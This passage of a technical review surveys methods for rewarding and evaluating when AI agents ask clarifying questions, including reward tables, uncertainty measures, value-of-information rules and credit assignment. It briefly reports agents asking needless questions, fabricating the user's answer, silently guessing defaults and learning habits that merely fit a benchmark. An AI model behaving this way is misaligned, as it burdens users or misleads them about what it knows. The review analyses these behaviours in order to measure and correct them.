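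In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose, although the reward contains no term for completing the task, which suggests that the model could use the answers it obtained. But with 30 test tasks of each kind, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the size of the improvement in pass rates is uncertain.

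Training on database tasks alone also improved asking on software tasks, and vice versa, though both improvements were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. It could instead have learned that these tasks always have several gaps and that the tool rewards narrow questions, since both are true of both kinds of task. A developer could test this by giving the trained model the versions with every gap filled in. If it still asked several questions per task, it would have learned a habit that fits the benchmark.

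### Rewarding the decision to ask

Some labels record only whether a question is needed, not what is missing. In PACIFIC, the set of financial questions that Li and colleagues used to train CIGAsk, each query is labeled ambiguous or clear. CIGAsk's information score measures how useful a question was, but it can't reward or penalize a rollout in which the agent never asks. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus at the end of each rollout that depends on the label and on whether the agent asked.

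He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, use a similar reward for a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days. The robot can ask what a person is trying to achieve, or which specific task they want help with. In the table, $c$ is the cost of asking:

| Case | Bonus in CIGAsk | Reward in PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Question needed, agent asks | +0.3 | $1-c$ |
| Question needed, agent doesn't ask | −0.3 | −1 |
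| Question not needed, agent asks | −0.3 | $-c$ |
| Question not needed, agent doesn't ask | 0 | 1 |

The incentive comes from the difference between asking and not asking in the same situation. In CIGAsk, asking gains 0.6 if the query is ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it is clear. If a proportion $p$ of similar-looking queries are ambiguous, asking pays when

$$0.6\,p > 0.3\,(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above one third. If staying silent on a clear query earned +0.3, as a symmetrical bonus would have it, the threshold would be one half. The bonus therefore favours asking when the agent is unsure. This calculation leaves out the reward for the final answer and GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group, both of which shift the threshold.

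In PACT, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $(1+c)/3$. He and colleagues call the penalty for unnecessary questions mild, but acting correctly without asking would have earned 1, so an unnecessary question lowers the reward by $1+c$.

Li and colleagues tested the bonus by training a 7-billion-parameter model without it. This model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% with the bonus. It also asked about fewer clear queries, 3.6% compared with 26.0%. The questions it did ask were worse, and about twice as many of them failed. In many of the failures, the model wrote both a question and a made-up answer instead of waiting for the user.

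The bonus thus made the agent ask far more often when a question was needed, but it also led to more unnecessary questions. This trade-off may depend on the model. With the same training method, Gemma-2-9B asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

The bonus's effect on answer quality is less certain. Overall F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3, and 0.703 with 0.5. The smallest and largest bonuses therefore did worse than none, even though both made the agent ask about more than two thirds of the ambiguous queries. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

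### What a label can get wrong

Labels take very little computation to use. With PACIFIC, the training program only has to check whether the agent asked and look up the label. HiL-Bench needs one call to the answering model per question, which the agent would need anyway to get its answer. Most of the work is done before training, and each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review.

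A question can also earn a reward because of its label even when it was relevant but unnecessary. Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue without giving the year, and the revenue was the same in both years covered by the table. An annotator might reasonably label the query as ambiguous, and a question about the year would earn CIGAsk's bonus, even though the answer is the same for either year. HiL-Bench avoids this by accepting only gaps that would make the result wrong if nobody filled them. A developer who lists every detail missing from a request could still reward unnecessary questions.

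Even a label that was right at first can become wrong as the agent learns. In the earlier booking example, the agent barely needed the answer once it could infer the user's wishes from past bookings, but a fixed label would still reward it for asking and penalize it for using what it had learned.

Some labels will stay correct longer than others. If the missing detail is an arbitrary number that only the user knows, even a much better model can't work it out. But a better model may recognize which reading of an ambiguous request the user probably meant. In HiL-Bench, the labels for the 36% of gaps that are ambiguous requests are therefore more likely to go out of date than the labels for missing numbers.

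He and colleagues base the labels on the robot's own guesses instead of fixing them in advance. The robot first lists what the person might want. A judge with access to the person's true needs then decides whether the list was good enough to act on. If it was, a question was unnecessary. The robot collects these judgements during the day and uses them to update its behaviour that night. A question about breakfast might count as needed on the first day and unnecessary on the fourth, once the robot knows the person's routine.

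In another version of PACT, training gives the robot a penalty of $c_{\text{err}}$ for each mistake that asking would have prevented and $c_{\text{ask}}$ for each question. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to ask when the probability of such a mistake is above $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{err}}$. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for a question, the robot should ask when that probability is above 10%. A label that only distinguishes "needed" from "not needed" can't represent this trade-off.

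### Repeating the no-question runs

HiL-Bench's two checks can also keep labels up to date during training. At regular checkpoints, the developer takes a sample of tasks and runs the current agent on each one several times without letting it ask, and several times with all the missing details filled in. The results fall into three main groups:

| Success without asking | Success with details filled in | What it means for the current agent |
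|---|---|---|
| Low | High | It needs the information |
| High | High | It can manage without the information |
| Low | Low | It can't do the task reliably even with the information |

A developer who ran only the version without questions would mistake the last group for tasks that require a question, and the agent would learn to ask for answers it couldn't use. A task in this group may move into the first group once the agent becomes more capable.

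A fixed cutoff between "low" and "high" can also mislead. In the 70/30 example, a cutoff of 50% would mark the question as unnecessary, even though a reliable answer is worth 0.3. A better method is to subtract the success rate without the missing details from the success rate with them, then compare the difference with the penalty for asking. The difference is roughly the most that all the answers together could be worth to the current agent, because an agent given the details from the start doesn't have to notice what is missing.

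A few runs per task give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will still fail eight runs in a row about 6% of the time. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the agent's success rate on one task is no higher than 5%. It is more practical to pool the results of similar tasks, such as all flight bookings with a missing deadline, and change their labels together.

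The developer should use the no-question rollouts only to measure the agent. Training on them would reward lucky guesses, and the agent would learn to guess more often. The developer should also sample tasks labelled as not needing a question, because some of those labels may come from an earlier version of the agent whose default assumption happened to be right, and a later version may have a different default.

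These runs test whole tasks, so they can't identify which of several questions the agent needed. To find out, the developer can fill in all the missing details except one, and repeat this for each detail. A task with four missing details then requires four extra sets of runs, so this makes sense only where the full comparison shows a large difference.

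## Do agents ask more when they are more uncertain?

The asking-rate test checks whether an agent asks more often when it is more uncertain. It looks for this pattern across many cases, whereas paired rollouts and labels are used to evaluate individual questions. The basic version requires a way to measure uncertainty, but no labels or reruns.

### Plotting questions against uncertainty

The developer stops the agent at each point where it could ask a question and measures its uncertainty before it decides whether to ask. Measuring later would be misleading, because an agent that had just received an answer would look confident. The developer then sorts the cases into bins by uncertainty and plots the share of cases in each bin where the agent asks.

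The table shows 500 invented cases, with 100 in each bin. The failure rates come from no-question runs.

| Measured uncertainty | Failures without asking | Well-behaved agent asks | Agent that always asks | Agent that ignores uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Second | 15% | 10% | 100% | 38% |
| Third | 30% | 38% | 100% | 42% |
| Fourth | 50% | 70% | 100% | 39% |
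| Highest fifth | 75% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

The well-behaved agent and the one that ignores uncertainty both ask in 40% of cases overall, so only the breakdown by bin distinguishes them.

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the pattern. It ranks the $n$ bins by uncertainty and by asking rate, then compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of bin $i$, and no rates are tied,

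$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The well-behaved agent scores 1 and the agent that ignores uncertainty scores −0.1. The correlation is undefined for the agent that always asks, because its rates are all equal. An agent whose asking rate rose steadily from 38% to 42% would also score 1, so the developer should also report the size of the rise. The well-behaved agent's rate rises by 78 percentage points. With 100 cases per bin, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small ups and downs in the last column are noise.

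A flat plot can also mean that the uncertainty measure is bad. To check, the developer can compute how well the measure predicts failure when the agent doesn't ask, using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(u_{\text{fail}}>u_{\text{succeed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{fail}}=u_{\text{succeed}})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure had higher measured uncertainty than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The measure in the table scores 0.81 if all cases in a bin count as tied. The failures have to come from runs in which the agent asked no questions. Otherwise a good question could prevent a failure that the measure predicted, and the measure would look wrong.

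### Four ways to measure uncertainty

| Measure | How it works | Extra cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent writes down how sure it is | A few tokens, or a short explanation |
| Token probabilities | The developer reads off how probable the agent's chosen action was | Almost nothing for a developer who runs the model |
| Disagreement | The agent generates several answers or plans, and the developer compares them | One generation per sample |
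| Simulated intents | A model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability | One or more extra calls to a model |

Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that stated confidence is the only practical measure of uncertainty for agents built on commercial models, because most providers don't reveal token probabilities and repeated sampling at every step is too slow. A developer who is training a model can read its token probabilities, which require the least extra computation of the three measures.

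Token probabilities combine doubt about wording with doubt about the plan. An agent may be unsure whether to write "book" or "reserve" while being certain about the flight. Comparing whole plans avoids this. If five of eight sampled plans leave from Oslo and three from Bergen, one simple measure of disagreement is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. If all eight leave from Oslo only because the agent always assumes Oslo, the disagreement is zero even though the user never named an airport. Simulating the user's possible intents can catch this mistake, but only if the model includes Bergen among them.

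Reinforcement learning can make token probabilities and disagreement between sampled plans misleading measures of uncertainty, even when training works as intended. Suppose an agent keeps training on the 70/30 request without being able to ask. Its best policy is to choose the more likely reading every time, so training pushes the probability of that choice towards 100%, although the choice is right only 70% of the time. The agent's token probabilities are then high and its sampled plans all agree. Stated confidence is less directly tied to the reward, but nothing keeps it accurate unless the developer also rewards accuracy.

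The developer can watch for this distortion by computing the AUC at several checkpoints. Using a fixed copy of the original model would stop the measure from drifting, but it would measure the copy's uncertainty instead of the agent's. The experiments below tested finished models and didn't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show how large the distortion is.

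### How well stated confidence predicts failure

Matsnev tested the stated confidence of five models on online shopping, household tasks in a text simulation, and simulated websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark with every prompt. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

The asking-rate test only needs an agent to rank its cases correctly, which an overconfident agent can still do. Matsnev multiplied together the confidence figures from all of GPT-5.1's steps and tested how well the product separated successful attempts from failed ones. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.88 for shopping, 0.90 to 0.96 for household tasks, and 0.46 to 0.66 for websites. The household score probably reflected the length of the attempt, since replacing the confidence figures with random numbers still gave an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts tended to take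 more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. An attempt's length isn't yet known when the agent has to decide whether to ask.

Asking for a confidence figure may also make the agent slightly worse at its task. Average success was 28.6% when the agent reported its confidence, 27.8% when it also kept earlier reports in its history, and 27.0% when it reported a second figure as well. Matsnev attributes the decline to the extra demands on the agent's reasoning. But with roughly 2,500 attempts per version, differences this small could be due to chance.

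The second figure was the agent's uncertainty about the request. An agent may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the user left something out, and asking the user mainly helps in the second case. Matsnev removed details from half of the shopping and household tasks and told agents to ask whenever their uncertainty about the request reached 0.5. The five models' average F1 for recognizing incomplete requests was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence figure, and 0.21 higher than with a single figure kept in the history.

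That is a clear improvement over a weak baseline. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The agents with two figures averaged an F1 of 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. On average, they correctly classified 68% of household requests and 49% of shopping requests, and the latter is about chance.

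### Why asking shouldn't simply follow uncertainty

Even if uncertainty could be measured perfectly, an agent shouldn't always ask more when it is more uncertain. A traveller can't tell an agent whether a flight will be delayed, and an agent that is unsure whether its code works should run the code instead of asking. The plot of asking rate against uncertainty should therefore count only uncertainty that the user can resolve.

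Whether an agent should ask also depends on the penalties for asking and for making a mistake. Under the rule from PACT, an agent should ask when the probability of a preventable mistake exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for the mistake. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the threshold is 10% for a mistake with a penalty of 1 and 1% for a mistake with a penalty of 10. If the mistake's penalty is only 0.1, the agent should never ask, however uncertain it is.

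When the stakes and the burden of asking are the same in every case, the ideal plot is a step, with the agent never asking below a threshold of uncertainty and always asking above it. The smooth rise in the earlier table makes sense only if each bin contains cases with different stakes, or if the agent's estimates are noisy. A developer who pools restaurant bookings with file deletions could see almost no relationship between uncertainty and asking, even if the agent made every decision correctly. Plotting each level of stakes separately is better.

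### Estimating a question's value before asking it

Dong and colleagues build stakes and costs into the decision itself. Their agent, described earlier, asks only when a question's estimated value exceeds its cost. To work out that value, it needs the probability of each possible answer $y$ to question $q$, which it estimates from the probability $b(\theta)$ of each user intent $\theta$:

$$p(y\mid q)\approx\sum_\theta p(y\mid q,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

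The language model also has to re-estimate the intents after each simulated answer, so with five yes/no questions it does this ten times before the agent makes one decision.

The agent had four tasks. The first two were guessing games, one with 100 possible animals and the other with 15 possible diseases. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a user would choose, after seeing the user's choices in five earlier rounds. In the fourth, it shopped online for a user, with details such as size and color removed from the user's request.

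This table gives the results when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. The guessing score combines both games, and the published figures imply that it counts ten animal games for every diagnosis.

| Task | Model | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | GPT-4.1 | 8.30 (always ten questions) | 9.07 |
| Guessing games | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.79 (model decides when to stop) | 4.05 |
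| Flights | GPT-4.1 | 0.22 (always two questions) | 0.25 |
| Flights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 (model decides when to stop) | 0.23 |
| Shopping | GPT-4.1 | 0.54 (no questions) | 0.52 |
| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 (asks below 70% confidence) | 0.50 |

The value-based rule did better than the alternatives on the guessing games and flights, and slightly worse on shopping. The alternatives had an advantage, because each of their scores comes from the best of many settings, chosen after seeing the results.

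One pair of games shows the effect of stakes. When diagnosing a patient, an agent that asked until it was 90% confident stopped after nine questions and got the diagnosis wrong, while the value-based agent asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer, while the other agent asked seventeen.

The rule has trouble with high costs. In a separate set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues varied the cost of a question:

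| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have done better by never asking.

A likely reason is that the model overestimates what questions are worth. With 100 equally likely animals, any yes/no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so its exact value is 0.01. An agent that calculated this correctly would not ask if each question carried a penalty of 0.05, even though seven well-chosen questions could identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. The rule looks only one question ahead, so it misses the value of a series. In the published example, however, the estimated value listed beside the first question is 0.26. Overestimates like this compensate for the rule's limitation when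 the penalty is low, because they keep the agent asking, but they make it ask too much when the penalty is high.

Dong and colleagues also found that the estimated probabilities matched actual accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where the penalty for a mistake was ten times as large.

### When people ask

People also seem to weigh uncertainty against the cost of acting. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, describe this with expected regret, which is how much someone should expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. If $r^*$ is the best available action and $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, then

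$$\mathrm{ExpRegret}(r^*)=\sum_g P(g)\Big[\max_r U(g,r)-U(g,r^*)\Big]$$

This equals the value of perfect information, the upper limit that Howard assigned to a clairvoyant. The model turns it into a probability of asking:

$$P(\text{ask})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\mathrm{ExpRegret}(r^*)-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the regret at which the person is equally likely to ask or act, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability of asking rises around that point.

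In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. The customer either almost certainly wanted one type of drink or was equally likely to want either of two types. The bar had two or four drinks of each type. Participants could list everything, list one type, or ask what the customer wanted.

When there were many drinks, people asked questions more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were few, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but they listed everything more often when they were unsure.

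The fitted model shows why. On a scale where the ideal reply is worth 1, the effort of listing everything reduced a reply's value by 0.32 with the long list and 0.11 with the short one. The other fitted values were $\tau=3.6$ and $c=0.18$. With the long list, an unsure bartender's best immediate reply is to list everything, so the regret is 0.32 and the formula gives a 62% chance of asking. If the bartender is fairly sure, naming the more likely type of drink has a regret of 0.17, and the chance falls to 49%. With the short list, the regret is 0.11 and the chance is 44%, whether or not the bartender is sure.

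An agent has little reason to ask more as its uncertainty grows if it can safely cover every possibility, for example by showing the user both flights. A flat asking-rate plot therefore doesn't always indicate a fault.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act after an instruction. For example, a friend might ask for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In high-stakes versions, a mistake could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but going from a little to a lot raised them by only 0.03 points. Higher stakes raised them by about 4.5 points.

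Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, where almost any uncertainty prompts people to consider asking. But the two uncertain conditions were similar, since guessing between two cabinets fails half the time and guessing among three fails two thirds of the time. Participants also only imagined the situations, so asking a question took no real effort.

### What current models do

Recent models notice that information is missing, but they are worse at judging how much. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CLEAT) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems covering mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and guessing games. In all but the guessing games, the developers know exactly how many missing facts, $k$, the model needs.

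In the logic problems, models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of problems, and giving the models the number of facts they needed improved their choices only modestly.

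Models often stopped asking too early. A bad first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, the rate of gathering enough information changed by at most 5 percentage points. When more facts were missing, the models that kept asking longer did better. Models that mentioned in their reasoning that the problem was incomplete were hardly more likely to gather enough information than those that didn't.

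An agent that stops asking too soon could still do well on an asking-rate test that covers only its first decision about whether to ask. It would ask about incomplete problems and not about complete ones, but stop after one question when it needed three. The developer should therefore repeat the test after every answer and record how much uncertainty remains when the agent stops asking.

Agents also differ greatly in how often they ask questions without being prompted to. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three agents for 100 sessions each on office tasks that were missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer sessions (3% compared with 11%), although the models differ in many other ways. Every task was missing information, so the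 experiment couldn't show whether the agents asked less when a request was clear.

When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude asked halfway through. In a related experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at set points, without waiting for the agent to ask. On short tool-use tasks with unclear goals, agents completed 78% of tasks within three attempts if the information arrived 10% of the way through, 44% if it arrived halfway, and 40% if it never arrived. An agent can therefore ask in the right cases but too late, which a plot of whether it ever asked would not show.

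In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged the questions that agents asked in long tasks with missing details. The judge marked GPT-5.2 as asking for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models as asking for too little in 31%.

Instructions can change how often an agent asks without improving its judgement about when to ask. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested data-science agents with one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them. With the first, agents asked many questions about ambiguous tasks, but also about fully specified ones. With the second, they asked fewer about both, and often silently chose a default measure of success when none was specified. On a plot of asking rate against uncertainty, changing the prompt would move the whole line up or down without making it much steeper.

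In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more often as goals became more complex, according to Anthropic's chart caption as reproduced by MarketNews. A blog summary by the software company Cosmic says Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* adds that Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on simple tasks.

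This is the right direction, but a task can be complex even when it's clear what the user wants. Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% to gather diagnostic information. The figures also don't measure how often Claude guessed when it should have asked.

### Fixed thresholds and adjustable ones

A simple way to control asking is to have the agent ask whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, but the best threshold varies between models. In Matsnev's household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.74 to 0.07, because it almost stopped asking. The same change raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's F1 from 0.71 to 0.88. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore be useless for another, and perhaps for the same model later in training.

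A fixed level also doesn't account for whether asking would help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* compared its robot with one that called a person whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had stopped exploring new ground. Such a robot may be stuck where the person can't help either. The paper's own robot also learned to predict how much progress would follow human help, and it raised fewer unnecessary alerts.

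Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, keep the threshold but apply it to the probability that help would materially improve the result. "Help" here can mean an answer from a person or the output of a tool. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting its missed-support error:

$$P(\text{agent acts alone}\mid\text{help would have improved the result})\le\alpha$$

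The best policy is provably to ask when the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold. Every request counts equally towards the total, so the agent should make the requests most likely to improve the result.

Nobody knows that probability exactly, so the method uses an estimated score and adjusts the threshold as it goes:

1. If the score is above the threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it still asks with a small probability $\mu$, because the developer can learn whether help would have mattered only by getting it.
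2. After each request, the developer compares the results with and without help.
3. If help mattered and the score was below the threshold, the threshold falls by $\eta(1-\mu-\alpha)/\mu$, where $\eta$ is a step size. If help mattered and the score was above the threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta\alpha$. If help didn't matter, the threshold stays where it is.

With $\mu=0.1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, one helpful request below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.08, while one above raises it by only 0.001. The large drop makes up for the cases below the threshold in which the agent didn't ask and so learned nothing.

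Kiyani and colleagues prove that this controls the error even if the score is poor or the mix of tasks changes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of missed cases is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1+2\eta/\mu}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\mu N}}+\frac{4\ln(4/\delta)}{3\mu N}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases so far in which help would have mattered. The guarantee is loose for realistic numbers. With the settings above and $\delta=0.05$, even 10,000 such cases guarantee only that the agent misses at most about 30% of them, although the target is 10%. In the experiments, the error did settle at the target.

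An agent that uses a poor score to decide when to ask will ask more than necessary. Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. They compared each score with letting the model decide for itself when to ask, at the same rate of missed cases. Using the model's own confidence as the score sometimes reduced requests and sometimes increased them sharply. A score learned from the text of the task and updated after each request reduced them in all 12 combinations of model and task.

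The guarantee covers only the share of helpful requests that the agent misses. It doesn't limit needless questions, and it treats a missed question about a seat the same as one about a medicine. The random requests also interrupt people when the score suggests that asking won't help. During training, a simulated user can answer those requests instead.

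## Which useful questions do these tests mark as useless?

Suppose an agent is about to delete some files and asks the user for permission. Users approve 95% of such deletions. A deletion the user wants is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −10, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. If the agent deletes without asking, it scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. If it asks first and does what the user says, it averages 0.95. Asking is worth the difference, 0.5, but 19 in 20 answers are "yes" and don't change what the agent does.

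### Scoring a "yes"

In a paired-rollout test with a user who would approve, the agent deletes the files and earns 1 whether or not it asked, so the question scores 0, or −0.1 if asking is penalized by 0.1. With a user who would refuse, the agent earns 0 if it asked and −10 if it didn't, so the question scores 10.

These scores average 0.5, which is correct, but the developer would need comparisons with about 76 different users for the true value to be twice the standard error. With 20 users, there is a 36% chance that nobody refuses and the question looks worthless. More rollouts with the same user don't help, because a user who wants the files gone will approve every time.

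The result also depends on what the agent does when it can't ask. A cautious agent might leave the files alone, so an approval would raise its reward from 0 to 1 and the question would get full credit. The test therefore gives a reckless agent, which would act without approval, no credit for most of its permission questions, although that agent has the most to gain from asking them.

The masked-answer test has a similar problem. If the baseline is the agent's average behaviour over all possible answers, and the agent always obeys, an approval scores ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, and a refusal scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The average is 0.20 nats. The question in the 70/30 example averaged 0.61 nats but was worth only 0.3, so even an exact average would rank these two questions in the wrong order, because the score doesn't account for the stakes.

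A fixed placeholder can inflate the score for an approval, as it does for other answers. An agent that waits for explicit permission, and deletes only 1% of the time after reading "No information found.", scores ln 100, or about 4.6. But it would score the same for asking permission to open a harmless text file.

### Averaging over the answers

The best repair is to score the answers the user might have given as well as the one they gave. For a paired-rollout test, the estimate becomes

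$$\hat g(h,q)=\sum_y p(y\mid h,q)\,\big(\bar U_{q,y}-\bar U_{0,y}\big)$$

Here $p(y\mid h,q)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $\bar U_{q,y}$ is the average result with the question for users who would answer $y$, and $\bar U_{0,y}$ is the average for the same users without it. In the deletion example, the developer needs one comparison with an approving user and one with a refusing user, and gets 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

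That replaces 76 comparisons with two, but the developer has to know how often users refuse. If the developer assumes 1% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.1. The refusing user's goal must also fit the conversation so far.

Another repair is to judge kinds of question instead of single ones, for example by averaging the scores of all requests to delete files. This needs no invented users, but the groups have to be narrow. Suppose 90% of deletion requests concern temporary files that nobody wants, and the other 10% are like the example above, where asking is worth 0.5. The average value is then 0.05, so with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the whole group looks useless. Grouping requests by what the agent is about to delete would separate the useful questions from the rest.

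### An agent that averages before it asks

REVOIR, the assistive agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, does this averaging before it asks anything, so its decision to ask doesn't depend on which answer the user gives. Like the agent of Dong and colleagues, it simulates possible answers and asks only if the best question's estimated value exceeds the penalty for asking it. In the question-answering experiments, it considered five things the user might mean and five possible questions, and only long messages carried a penalty.

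The experiments used ambiguous queries such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to any of several film and television versions. The table shows results with the small model Llama-3.1-8B when the conversation ended with the agent's answer. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The information-gain version of REVOIR uses the reduction in uncertainty instead of the value of the response.

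| Method | Questions | Correctness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | not given |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| Best of 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 73,900 |
| Information gain, short messages | 2.0 | 0.526 | not given |
| Information gain, long messages | 9.1 | 0.536 | not given |
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, long messages | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21,500 |
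| Shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | not given |

The comparison with information gain is the most informative because the two versions are otherwise identical. When long messages carried no penalty, the information-gain version asked far more questions and still did worse. REVOIR's advantage over plain ReAct is less impressive. REVOIR asked half as many questions and was about as correct, but it used four times as many tokens.

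REVOIR also adjusted how many questions it asked when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With long messages, its number of questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6, while ReAct's rose from 3.8 to 4.5.

In the second set of experiments, agents prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, about six points more than an agent that always asked. It also beat an agent fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions by 13 to 15 points, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the agent that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions. So the examples, as well as the choice of questions, account for much of its lead.

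Averaging over simulated answers can still undervalue a useful confirmation question. If none of the five proposed meanings is "the user wants to keep these files", every simulated user approves the deletion, so asking about it looks worthless. A list this short can easily omit an unlikely meaning, even when overlooking it would be harmful.

### Answers that matter late

Paired rollouts, unlike the basic masked-answer test, capture an answer's effects on later actions. But an agent's mistakes during a rollout can hide those effects.

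Suppose a user's answer about their budget raises the chance of choosing the right hotel from 50% to 100%. If the agent chooses immediately, about four rollouts in each branch are enough for the effect to be twice the standard error. But suppose the agent must first complete ten other steps, each with a 5% chance of ruining the task. It completes all ten 60% of the time, so the answer raises success from 30% to 60%, and the developer needs about 20 rollouts in each branch to reach the same ratio.

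A developer can reduce this noise by ending the test at the step where the agent uses the answer and checking whether it chose the right hotel. The developer has to know in advance which step that is, which is realistic for a hotel's price but less so for a remark about the user's taste that influences a dozen small choices.

Some of a question's benefits may come after the task has ended. If a user explains once that they never fly on Sundays, the agent may not need to ask again on later trips. A test that stops at the end of the first booking doesn't measure this benefit. The developer could treat a series of bookings for the same user as one episode, but each comparison would then take several times as much computation.

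### Answers that matter together

A test can undervalue answers that help only in combination. In HiL-Bench, for example, an agent must fill every gap in a task to pass, so an agent that fills only one of four gaps still fails.

When a task has several gaps that must all be filled, the value paired rollouts assign to the first answer depends on whether the agent goes on to ask about the others. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%. Suppose a task has four independent gaps and an agent succeeds exactly when it fills all four. Filling one gap for Claude raises its chance of success from 14% to 23%. Filling the same gap for GPT-5.3-Codex raises its chance from 0.04% to 0.27%, which is too small an effect to detect with any practical number of rollouts. The question is equally necessary for both agents,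 but GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever asks all of the other three.

The developer can fix this by filling in all the other gaps in both branches, so that only the answer under test differs. Each of the four answers then raises success from 0 to 1. These scores show that each answer is necessary, but they don't show how to divide the credit, because they add up to 4 and the task is worth only 1.

A test that fills in all the other information before judging a question fails when two answers can replace each other. Suppose a traveller's arrival deadline and meeting time would each tell the agent which flight to book. Once the agent knows one, the other adds nothing, so the test marks both questions as useless. An agent that then asks neither question books the wrong flight.

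A fairer method averages each answer's gain over every order the answers could arrive in, a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. The two interchangeable answers then get half the credit each, and so do two answers that are useful only together. With four missing details, the developer must run the agent on all 16 combinations of known and unknown details, instead of the five needed to leave out one at a time, so the full calculation makes sense only for a sample of tasks.

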